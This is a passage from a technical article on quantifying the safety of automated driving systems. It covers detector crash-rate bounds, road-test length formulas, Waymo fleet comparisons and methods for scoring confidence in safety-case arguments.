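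The human rate is also an estimate, so a cautious developer would compare the upper bound for the ADS with a lower bound for human drivers. If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, the comparison holds with at least 95% confidence.

### The PointPillars figure per hour

The published bound for the PointPillars detector is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per state, where a state lasts 0.1 seconds. An hour has 36,000 states, so the bound is 0.008 crashes per hour, or one crash in 126 hours. At 40 km/h that is one crash in about 5,000 km, or 319 per million miles.

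Salay and colleagues set no target for the detector. The proper benchmark would be an official rate, broken down by severity, at which people in small German cities drive into stopped cars in clear daylight. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rough substitute, a human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles. The figure comes from a study of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

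The result depends heavily on which end of the detector's confidence intervals goes into the formula:

| Values used for the detector | Crashes per hour | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ends of the intervals | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| Observed rates | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 |
| Upper ends (the published figure) | 8 × 10⁻³ | 319 |
| Human drivers in the IIHS study, at 40 km/h | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.06 |

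The detector seems to cause fewer than half as many crashes as human drivers when calculated with the observed rates, but 78 times as many with the upper ends. A safety case has to use the upper ends, because the low figure may be due to luck in a small test.

If the upper bound is above the target, the evidence has not shown that the detector is safe enough. The evidence shows that the detector is unsafe only if the lower bound is also above the target. Here the target, which is the human rate, lies between the two bounds, so the data do not show whether the detector is safe enough. The developer should not release the vehicle in either case, but a detector that has not been shown to be safe may need only more testing, while one that has been shown to be unsafe needs a new design.

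The case study's cautious assumptions inflate the published bound. If a stopped car waited at one in five junctions instead of every junction, and half the dangerous patterns ended in a crash instead of all of them, the bound would fall to 32 per million miles, which is still eight times the human rate. The hourly figure also assumes constant driving at 40 km/h. At an average of 20 km/h, the vehicle would pass half as many junctions per hour, which would halve the hourly rate but not the rate per mile.

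Other features of the comparison make the detector look better than it is. The human rate includes other crashes besides collisions with stopped cars, so a matching benchmark would be lower. The independence assumption could make the bound several hundred times too low. The calculated figure also omits the remainder, γres, which covers every other crash the detector could cause, such as by overlooking a pedestrian or braking for a shadow. If collisions with stopped cars made up a fifth of all the crashes the detector could cause, the remainder would add four times the calculated figure.

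### Driving until the target is proved

A developer could avoid all these assumptions by testing the whole vehicle on the road. If harmful events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The validation target is the T at which this chance falls to a chosen level α:

```
T = −ln(α) / λ
```

For λ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and α = 0.05, T is 3.0 / (1.5 × 10⁻⁷), or the 20 million hours from the previous section. One vehicle would have to drive day and night for about 2,300 years without severely injuring anyone.

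The test is also hard to pass. A vehicle that just meets the target has a 5% chance of getting through without an event, and one that is twice as good has only a 22% chance. Allowing a few events makes the test fairer but longer:

| Severe injuries allowed | Hours needed | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 22% | 74% |
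| 1 | 32 million | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 52 million | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 113 million | 77% | over 99% |

To have a 95% chance of passing the zero-event test, a vehicle would need a true rate 58 times lower than the target.

In a 2016 paper, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate the reliability of autonomous vehicles. For a limit of one death in 100 million miles, the formula gives a test of 300 million miles without a death. Betschinske and colleagues cite the paper to support their view that such a test is not feasible at higher levels of automation. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification on the safety of automated driving, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. If so, road testing can supply only a small part of the evidence.

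### Ten ways to shorten the test

ISO 21448 uses the zero-event formula in its automatic-braking example, and Betschinske and colleagues take that example as their base model. Under the formula, demonstrating the earlier limit of one unintended braking in 20 million km at 95% confidence requires 60 million km of driving without any unintended braking.

If an event occurs before the end of the test, the vehicle has failed and the developer must start a new test, because extending the old one would weaken the result. Suppose a team plans a zero-event test, sees one event and then extends the test to the length that allows one event. A vehicle exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that chance.

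Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving:

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the limit on harm into a limit on behaviour | Not every hazardous behaviour hurts someone | The factors may depend on each other |
| Split the behaviour into a trigger and a failure | Triggers are more frequent, so their rate is quicker to measure | Data from older systems may not apply |
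| Test redundant channels separately | Each channel may fail more often than the vehicle | Channels may fail together |
| Lower the required confidence | The formula gives a shorter distance | It is hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | The test can continue after an event | Rules that allow early acceptance reject many good systems |
| Bayesian statistics | Earlier evidence counts | No standard method for choosing the prior |
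| High-yield routes | More events occur per km | No established correction for the bias |
| Extreme value analysis | Near misses help predict rare events | The result depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Virtual field test | Old recordings replace new drives | New sensors record different data |
| Scenario-based testing | Simulations or test tracks replace road driving | No agreed level of coverage |

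They rated each approach on four criteria: whether its effect can be calculated, what threatens its validity, which steps are still missing, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. They describe the ratings as subjective.

Lowering the confidence level is the easiest option to apply. ISO 21448 prescribes no level, but Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67%. Raising that to 99% would make the test about 4.2 times as long. (They give a factor of 4.6, which corresponds to a starting level of 63%.) A developer could therefore cut the test driving to about a quarter by lowering the level from 99% to 67%, without learning anything more about the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues warn that others may see this as negligence.

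Sequential testing compares two hypotheses as the data come in and stops when one is much more likely than the other. At 99% confidence, even the shortest sequential test is shorter than the ordinary zero-event test only if the team accepts a more than 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough. The main advantage of sequential testing is that the team does not have to start over after a single event.

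High-yield routes expose the vehicle to more difficult conditions than normal driving does, so the team has to weight each event by its condition's share of normal driving divided by that condition's share of the test. If night driving makes up 10% of normal use but half of the test, a night event counts as 0.2 events and a daytime event as 1.8. This technique, importance sampling, is common in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had used it in field tests. A road test has so many conditions that the weights would be very hard to determine. But the team can safely leave out conditions in which the system is switched off.

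Extreme value analysis uses more of the data from a test than counting collisions does. Engineers record how close the vehicle came to a collision, fit a distribution to the most extreme values and extrapolate to an actual collision. Studies by Åsljung and others obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than a zero-event test needs, but the estimates depended on how closeness was measured. The extrapolation assumes that collisions develop like near misses, yet if a detector never registers the other car, the vehicle may collide with it without any near misses beforehand.

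In a virtual field test, engineers replay recorded sensor data through new software. This is common practice as long as the hardware stays the same, because a new camera, or the same camera in a new position, would have recorded different data. A supplier claimed in 2021 that it could convert old recordings for new sensors, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details.

Scenario-based testing adds up the expected harm over simulated or staged scenarios, much like the calculations in the previous sections. Engineers need real driving data to judge whether the list of scenarios is complete, and there is no published threshold for how complete it must be.

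The review concludes that every approach has missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace field testing. It also finds hardly any validations worked out in detail in the literature. Developers can combine approaches, but the weaknesses accumulate too. For example, a virtual field test on high-yield routes would need both valid conversion of the recordings and valid weights.

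### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The zero-event formula leaves out what the developer learned before the road test. Bayesian statistics can include it, but the result depends on the choice of prior. A flat prior on the failure rate gives the same 20 million hours as the ordinary formula. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the requirement to 12.8 million hours without any additional evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

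Zhao and colleagues would instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior that fits the engineers' justified beliefs. For a rate per hour and a test without events, the confidence that the vehicle meets the target is

```
C = θ × e^(−εT) / [ θ × e^(−εT) + (1 − θ) × e^(−λT) ]

λ = target
ε = a lower rate that the engineers believe the vehicle achieves
θ = their prior confidence that the true rate is at most ε
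T = hours driven without an event
```

The worst prior places the share θ of its probability exactly at ε and the rest just above λ, where a vehicle that misses the target is most likely to pass the test undetected.

Take the target of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and suppose that the engineers believe the vehicle is ten times better than that. To reach 95% confidence, they need:

| Prior confidence (θ) | Event-free hours |
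|---|---|
| 10% | 38 million |
| 50% | 22 million |
| 80% | 12 million |
| 90% | 5.5 million |

Moderate prior confidence therefore does not shorten the test below the ordinary 20 million hours, and even 90% confidence leaves a test that few developers could complete before release. The method is more useful for claims about single components, where the rates are less extreme.

A single event during the test would reduce the confidence to zero, because the worst prior would then place the share θ at a failure rate of zero, where an event is impossible. To avoid this, engineers would also have to justify a lower limit on the failure rate. That is easy for a perception system, since nobody believes it to be perfect, but the result depends on the limit they choose.

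The prior confidence has to come from the development process. Zhao and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts. The first is irreducible, because some images are ambiguous even to people. The second arises when the architecture cannot represent the best solution, and the third when training fails to find the best network the architecture allows. They argue that good development aims to reduce the last two parts to zero, and that evidence of success can support a prior. This argument works for ranking development methods, but it is a weak basis for a figure such as 90% confidence in 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. For a driving perception system, the irreducible part alone may be far larger than that rate.

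### What fleets on the road show

Robotaxi fleets have now driven distances that seemed out of reach when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An earlier version of Waymo's page describes the human benchmark as covering surface streets, so motorway driving would need a separate comparison.

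In September 2026 Waymo claimed that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). It also claimed a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The injury figures imply about 185 crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles against 3.8. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.77 per million miles, which gives a residual margin of 4.9 as a ratio. With this many crashes, chance no longer plausibly explains the difference. The main uncertainty is whether the benchmark is fair.

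*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers the first 56.7 million miles and compares eleven types of crash separately. Such a breakdown can reveal a type in which the vehicles do worse than people even though their overall crash rate is lower.

The IIHS study, which provides an outside check, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. That is about 64 crashes, so the upper bound is 1.6 per million miles and the margin is 2.6. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A regulator that required the vehicles to be twice as safe as human drivers would find the observed rates good enough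 overall and in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but not in San Francisco.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS makes a similar point in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which explains that companies must report crashes to the federal database but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. The reporting rules can also distort the comparison in either direction. If human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, for example, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

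The fleet's 271.3 million miles are too few to show that the death rate is at most one per 100 million miles. That would take 300 million miles, even if none of them involved a death. The software has presumably also changed over those miles, so they do not all count as evidence for the current version.

The bound of 319 crashes per million miles for PointPillars is about 250 times the rate that IIHS found for Waymo. This ratio compares a cautious bound for a single lidar detector with no backup to the observed record of complete vehicles, so it does not mean that Waymo's detector is 250 times better. The fleet's crash rate also doesn't show the miss rate of any one detector, because other sensors and cautious driving may prevent misses from causing crashes.

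Fleet data can test a bottom-up prediction. Suppose a safety case predicts at most one crash per million miles and the fleet has 12 crashes in its first 5 million. If the prediction were right, the chance of 12 or more would be at most about 0.5%, so some factor in the calculation is probably wrong. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren) includes this check in the safety argument. It compares the predicted probability of each kind of accident or near-accident with an acceptable frequency, and one goal in its GSN tree requires the developer to keep collecting operational data to confirm or reject the models. A fleet rate that matches the prediction is weaker evidence, because an overestimate of exposure can cancel an underestimate of the miss rate.

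### When the margin is negative

It is normal for a first estimate to miss the target. According to Werling and colleagues, developers can shift the risk budget between scenarios only within limits, and must otherwise change the design or replace cautious assumptions with data. The estimated risk then tends to fall steadily, but it occasionally rises when new data are worse than the assumption they replace.

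More data help most at the leaf that dominates the sum. For PointPillars, this is the miss rate in crowded scenes. Ten times as many crowded frames with the same share of misses would lower the published bound to about 37 crashes per million miles, which is still nine times the human rate. Normal scenes would then dominate the sum. More data could also make the margin worse if the true miss rate in crowded scenes is higher than the rate in the 67 frames.

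In theory, a better detector could achieve much more. Halving the bound on the miss rate in crowded scenes, from 0.110 to 0.055, makes 14 misses in an approach about 1,750 times less likely if the misses are independent, but only half as likely if the detector misses the same car in every frame. The developer should therefore find out how misses cluster before investing in a lower average miss rate. A second type of sensor can detect cars that the first persistently misses, unless one of the common causes discussed in the previous section affects both.

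The developer can also narrow the ODD. Excluding crowded scenes would lower the PointPillars figure to about 37 per million miles, as much as the additional testing would. However, the vehicle would have to recognise a crowded scene to avoid it, and a detector that misses objects will undercount them. Restrictions that do not depend on the detector, such as a lower speed or a fixed set of streets, are easier to enforce.

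Zhao and colleagues describe a practice in which operators put a system into service on insufficient evidence, accept the remaining risk, and limit it with restrictions that they relax as their confidence grows. Injuries are so rare that operators can't quickly confirm that such a system meets its target, but even a few injuries can show that it doesn't. If the 10,000 vehicles in the previous section's example together drove a million hours a year, two severe injuries in the first two years would be a strong warning, because a system exactly at the target would have less than a 4% chance of causing that many.

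## Can confidence in the argument itself be quantified?

A 95% upper confidence bound accounts for sampling error in the test, but not for the possibility that the misses cluster, that the labels are wrong or that nobody thought of an important scenario. These doubts concern the argument itself, and they can matter far more than sampling error.

Suppose a safety case gives a crash rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The expected rate is then

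```
0.95 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour
```

This is 500 times the argued rate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Further tests that lowered the argued rate to 10⁻⁹ would hardly change the result, while reducing the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1% would cut the result to about 10⁻⁶. The developer could also limit the damage a flaw can do, for example by lowering the top speed.

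Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the general formula:

```
R = Pok × Rok + (1 − Pok) × R¬ok

Pok  = probability that the argument is correct
Rok  = risk if it is correct
R¬ok = risk without the argument
```

For PointPillars, the crash rate was 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state when misses were independent and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ when all the misses in an approach occurred together. Someone who gives the second possibility a 10% chance should expect a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 70 times the published figure. The 10% is hard to justify, since no test measured it.

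Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish internal probabilities, which are part of the claims, from external ones, which express how strongly an assessor believes the claims. A bound on a miss rate is internal, and the 10% is external. The safety-case templates by Bloomfield and colleagues keep the two apart by starting with the confidence from a statistical test, then separately adding doubt about whether the assumptions hold. In 2021 they still described the "calculus of confidence" for combining them as a research topic.

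### Multiplying and averaging

The simplest proposal is to multiply the probabilities that the individual claims are true. Twenty independent claims at 0.99 each give 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If nothing is known about how the claims depend on each other, the probability that all twenty are true can be anywhere from 0.80, if no two are ever false together, to 0.99, if all are false whenever one is.

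Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the lower limit. They no longer do so for general use, because the results keep falling as the tree grows and hardly depend on what the argument is. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the lower claims support the upper one. For three claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the formulas give:

| How the three claims support the upper one | Formula | Confidence in the upper claim |
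|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Chain rule, with 0.89 and 0.95 for the later claims | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Average | 0.85 |
| All cover the same concerns | Highest value | 0.90 |
| Independent checks on the same concerns | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

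The remaining doubt is 45% in the first row and 0.3% in the last, so the choice of formula can matter much more than confidence in any one claim.

Each result is then multiplied by the confidence in a side claim, which states the conditions for the step to be valid. In one example, assessors are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automated analysis. If the two checks are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying by 90% confidence in the side claim that they are sufficiently independent reduces this to just under 90%, which is less than testing alone provided. But a second check that agrees with the first should not lower confidence. If the checks turn out not to be independent, testing still gives 95% confidence, so a better figure is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. A team that used the published formula to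 plan its work might drop a useful check.

### Bayesian networks

The Bayesian network in BMW's framework describes physical quantities such as speed and detection distance. In a network for argument confidence, the variables are claims, such as that the specification is correct or that the tests used the right standard for judging results. The arrows show which claims depend on others. The network can also include a problem that affects several claims at once, such as wrong labels, which could undermine the claims about a detector in both dry weather and rain.

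Rushby's testing example, with pass rates of 98.5% for a correct system and 33% for an incorrect one, comes from such a network. Before testing, the assessors are 98.5% confident that the system is correct. A pass raises this to 99.5%, and a failure lowers it only to 59%, so they would still consider a system that failed its tests more likely correct than not. Most of the final confidence comes from the starting value. If they had started at 50%, a pass would have raised their confidence to only 75%.

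Denney, Pai and Habli proposed building a Bayesian network automatically from the argument tree. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the tree doesn't show how claims on the same level depend on each other, so a network copied from it lacks the method's main advantage. Someone has to add those dependencies and the probabilities by hand.

### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

A single probability cannot show whether an assessor has balanced evidence or no evidence at all. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the assessor can leave part of the total of 1 unassigned. Suppose that, based on one piece of evidence, the assessor assigns 0.7 to "the claim is true" and 0.1 to "the claim is false", and leaves 0.2 unassigned. The belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility, the highest probability the evidence allows, is 0.9.

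Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence. If a second piece assigns 0.6 to true, 0.1 to false and 0.3 to neither, the calculation is:

```
true:      0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.75
false:     0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06
neither:   0.2 × 0.3                         = 0.06
conflict:  0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6             = 0.13
```

The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 0.86 for true and 0.07 each for false and neither. Belief has risen because two sources agree, but the rise would be unjustified if both were reviews of the same test data.

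Discarding the conflict can produce absurd results. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to a red traffic light and 0.01 to yellow, while another assigns 0.99 to green and 0.01 to yellow. Yellow is the only colour both allow, so the rule assigns it complete certainty. Bloomfield and Rushby take the large number of proposed alternative rules as a sign that the details remain unsettled.

### Subjective Logic and defeaters

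Subjective Logic, which CUBICS uses for failure rates, also divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply it to a detector for traffic cones at motorway construction sites. The detector found 2,334 cones in a test and missed 106:

```
belief      = 2334 / (2334 + 106 + 2) = 0.9558
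disbelief   =  106 / (2334 + 106 + 2) = 0.0434
uncertainty =    2 / (2334 + 106 + 2) = 0.0008
```

They add some uncertainty by hand because the quality of the data set is not fully known. They then use the opinion as confidence in a claim about the detector's performance, although the 0.9558 is essentially the detection rate. The test would make it almost certain that the detector finds at least 90% of cones and very unlikely that it finds at least 97%, but the formula gives both claims the same belief.

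The method can also include defeaters. An operator called the refuting challenger moves belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. If a challenge moved a fifth of the belief, the cone detector's opinion would change to 0.76 belief and 0.23 disbelief. The operator suits a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the claim false. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the support for a claim, so moving belief to uncertainty would make more sense.

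Herd and Heinemann use the operator while the vehicle is driving. A monitor checks in each frame whether the detector has missed too large a share of the nearby cones. Confidence rises slowly while there are no violations and drops immediately when there is one. They depart from Bayesian updating to get this quick reaction, which is reasonable for an alarm, but the result can no longer serve as the probability Pok in the formula above. The demonstration also takes the true positions of the cones from a simulator, which a vehicle on the road would not have.

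A simpler approach is to count defeaters. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a software tool that calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the number of defeaters ruled out. One goal in its example is marked 15/29, or 52%. If the team added 29 trivial defeaters and dismissed them all, the share would rise to 44/58, or 76%, even though the team had learned nothing new about the system. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the team's reasons for raising and dismissing each defeater so that reviewers can check them.

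### Graydon and Holloway's test

At NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had an unsuitable example.

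In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway apply a Dempster–Shafer technique to an argument over 21 hazards, giving every hazard equal weight as the technique's original example did. When the evidence for a single hazard changes from good to very bad, the score for the whole system falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the other twenty hazards mask the change. If the analyst then merges nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one, the score drops to 0.079, although the system and the evidence are the same.

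In another technique, confidence that the system is safe depends partly on confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Lowering confidence in the list from 85% to 0.1% reduces confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. A third technique uses a questionnaire to assess the trustworthiness of the hazard list. Two incompetent engineers could get top marks on it if they worked independently, attended the workshops and had a record of their competency, even a poor one, because one question is only about whether such information exists.

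A fourth technique considers how often a system fails separately from how severe the failures are, so it gives the same result whether the most frequent failures are harmless or catastrophic.

The evidence in favour of the techniques was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged small arguments on a verbal scale. When the same student judged the same conclusion twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 categories, and the technique's predictions differed from the students' judgements by about as much. Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging, but the experimenters had used the same data to calibrate the technique and to test it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they had no data on its accuracy.

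Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is no plausible justification for relying on any of these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They do not dispute the underlying probability theory. To validate a technique, researchers would need to show that different people get similar results from the same argument, that different sound arguments for the same system score similarly, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last is especially hard to show because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

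### How well the replies work

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the techniques use one number to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In their method, assessors check the logic and resolve the defeaters before calculating a score, so a hazard with very bad evidence would stop the assessment before that point. Their formula also gives a lower result, as it should, when confidence in the hazard list is lower. If confidence in the claims about the hazards is 90%, the result is 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, 76.5% when it is 85%, and almost zero when it is 0.01%.

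The reply is convincing for extreme cases but less so for moderate ones. Suppose assessors accept twenty hazard claims as true, nineteen with 99% confidence and one with 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a weighted average for arguments over separate hazards, which gives 97.6% with equal weights. But if the upper claim is that the vehicle handles all twenty hazards, it cannot be more probable than the weakest of the twenty claims, so confidence can be at most 70%. An average would be correct if exactly one of the claims mattered, for instance if each covered a different country and the vehicle would be sold in only one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice and investigate the weak claim, which is good advice, but the 97.6% would not prompt them to do so.

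They argue that the scenario in which analysts divide hazards differently is contrived, because a hazard argument should have natural divisions and confidence in smaller parts would change accordingly. Their report contains worked examples but no experiment with assessors, so it doesn't provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

Both sides agree that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) try to combine words and numbers. Users describe their confidence in words such as "high", and the program represents each word as a fuzzy set, to which a value can belong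 partially. This makes the input easier to understand, but calculations based on vague judgements still need validating.

### Sufficiency without a single score

Assurance 2.0 makes a numerical confidence estimate optional. Assessors first check that the argument's steps are deductive and that the evidence supports the leaf claims. They then look for defeaters, partly to counter confirmation bias. In the PointPillars case, one defeater would be "the detector misses the same car in frame after frame". The team could answer it with recordings of complete approaches, change the argument so that it no longer needs independence, or accept it as a residual doubt.

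A residual doubt remains in the finished case, with a reason for accepting it. Bloomfield and Rushby sort such doubts into four classes:

- A significant doubt poses too much risk by itself, so the team has to treat it as a defeater and resolve it.
- A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but many of them together might not be.
- A manageable group consists of minor doubts whose combined risk is still acceptable.
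- A negligible doubt poses too little risk to matter even if there are many like it.

Suppose each unusual vehicle type missing from the test data might add 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour, and the developer has reserved 5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour for such gaps. Ten missing types would be manageable, but a hundred would exceed the reserve. The classification therefore still requires a rough estimate of risk, though not a probability that the whole argument is correct.

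The assessors accept the case when only negligible or manageable doubts remain and they believe no credible new information would change their judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a case indefeasible. They recommend calculating confidence only once a case meets this standard, to compare arguments, find weak claims or decide where more evidence is worth gathering. This is sensible because a comparison can be informative even if every value is somewhat too high. The calculation does not produce a reliable Pok, so a developer who needs the expected rate of harm can only try several values of Pok and see how much the rate changes.

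The approach does not seem to be in wide use yet. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory were each named as a way of gaining confidence by at most two of 19 practitioners in a study.

### Two applications to automated vehicles

Chen and colleagues use Assurance 2.0 as the basis of their framework for end-to-end driving systems. Their framework has 15 development stages, each with the same six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For labelling, these could be the annotators, their software, the instructions, the images and labels, an audit of label errors, and company policy. Under each heading, the team can look for defeaters, such as instructions that don't say how to label a half-hidden pedestrian.

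This gives 90 places to look, which helps with completeness but would make a simple confidence calculation uninformative. If each place had one claim with 99% confidence, the product would be 40%, and the lower limit without assuming independence would be 10%. Chen and colleagues list confidence measurement, residual doubts and the practical handling of defeaters among the limitations of Assurance 2.0. Their research questions concern the completeness of safety cases, the effort of producing them and how well people understand them. The case study demonstrates one way to organise a large argument, but does not test whether assessors' confidence in it is justified.

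*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) calculates a confidence score while a vehicle is driving. Its example is the object detector of an automated parking system, which must not let the car hit a pedestrian. The method starts from a hazard analysis and a fault tree, and turns each event in the tree into a variable of a Bayesian network. Other variables describe how well the data cover the relevant scenarios, how uncertain the neural network is and how thorough the tests were. To measure the neural network's uncertainty, the method runs it several times with random parts switched off and checks how much its outputs vary.

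Experts set the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. During a drive, the program enters the current weather, road type and speed into the network, which returns a new score. When it starts to rain, for example, the score can change without anyone revising the safety case. A vehicle could slow down or stop when the score is low.

The researchers ran the program in the CARLA simulator and showed that it can produce scores during a drive. They report no comparison of the scores with the detector's actual errors, though this would be simple to check in a simulator. When the score is 0.9, the detector should be right about 90% of the time. If it were right only 70% of the time, the score would be dangerously optimistic.

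The ODD limits they learn from simulation data also need checking, because the published rules contradict each other. In the same light, fog and sun conditions, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. A confidence score calculated from such limits could be wrong even if every probability in the network were right.

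## Where do human experts have to review the case?

More testing cannot settle every doubt about a safety case, so experts have to judge the rest. Their judgements can change the result more than any test. In the PointPillars calculation, the assumption about how missed detections cluster changed the estimated crash rate 700-fold.

Six such judgements recur in the published calculations:

| Judgement | Who can assess it | What the reviewer should ask | Answer that should stop a release |
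|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | Safety engineers, accident investigators, test drivers | When did the team last find a new hazard, and how? | New hazards still turn up in test drives, and no part of the risk budget covers them |
| The misperception patterns and conditions are the right ones | Perception engineers, vehicle-dynamics specialists | Which detector errors did the team leave out, and why? | Some simulated crashes contain none of the listed patterns |
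| Failures are independent | Statisticians, system architects | What could make these parts fail together? | The vehicle meets the target only if failures are independent, and nobody has measured joint failures |
| The test data represent the road | Data engineers, people who know the area | Which conditions in the ODD are rare or missing in the data? | A common condition has too few recordings to support a bound |
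| The fixed values are cautious | A specialist for each value | In which direction could the value be wrong? | A plausible but worse value puts the total above the target |
| The benchmark is fair | Accident statisticians, the public authority | Would the vehicle pass with another reasonable benchmark? | The developer chose the benchmark after seeing the results |

Yu and colleagues chose the nine driving situations in the SimLingo safety case themselves, based on what a vehicle normally does on the road. An order to pull out of a parking space doesn't clearly fit any of them. A reviewer can quickly notice this mismatch, which tests based on the list would not reveal.

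Two groups that list hazards separately can estimate how many both have missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one group lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second group found 24 of the first group's 40 hazards, or 60%. If its 30 hazards are also 60% of all hazards, there are 50 in total, and the combined list of 46 is missing about four. If only 12 hazards appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100, and 42 are unlisted. The estimate is too low when both groups overlook the same hazards, so the groups should have different backgrounds.

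Choosing the misperception patterns takes knowledge of both the detector and the vehicle. The PointPillars case study counts only missed cars. A reviewer who knows how tracking works would also ask what the vehicle does if the detector places a stopped car in the next lane.

The reviewer should check whether the team ever revisited any provisional assumption of independence. Werling and colleagues assume that the three sensors fail independently "in this first analysis", and their later simulation removes only part of that assumption. A reviewer would therefore ask for recordings of the same encounters from all three channels.

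A large set of test data can still lack the detail a claim needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) observes that assessors often have to work with such records, which limits the claims they can justify. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 km without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per km. If the log does not include the weather, the result supports no claim about rain, since all the driving may have been in dry weather. If weather records show that at least 5,000 km were in rain, the bound for rain is 6 × 10⁻⁴ failures per km, 20 times the overall bound.

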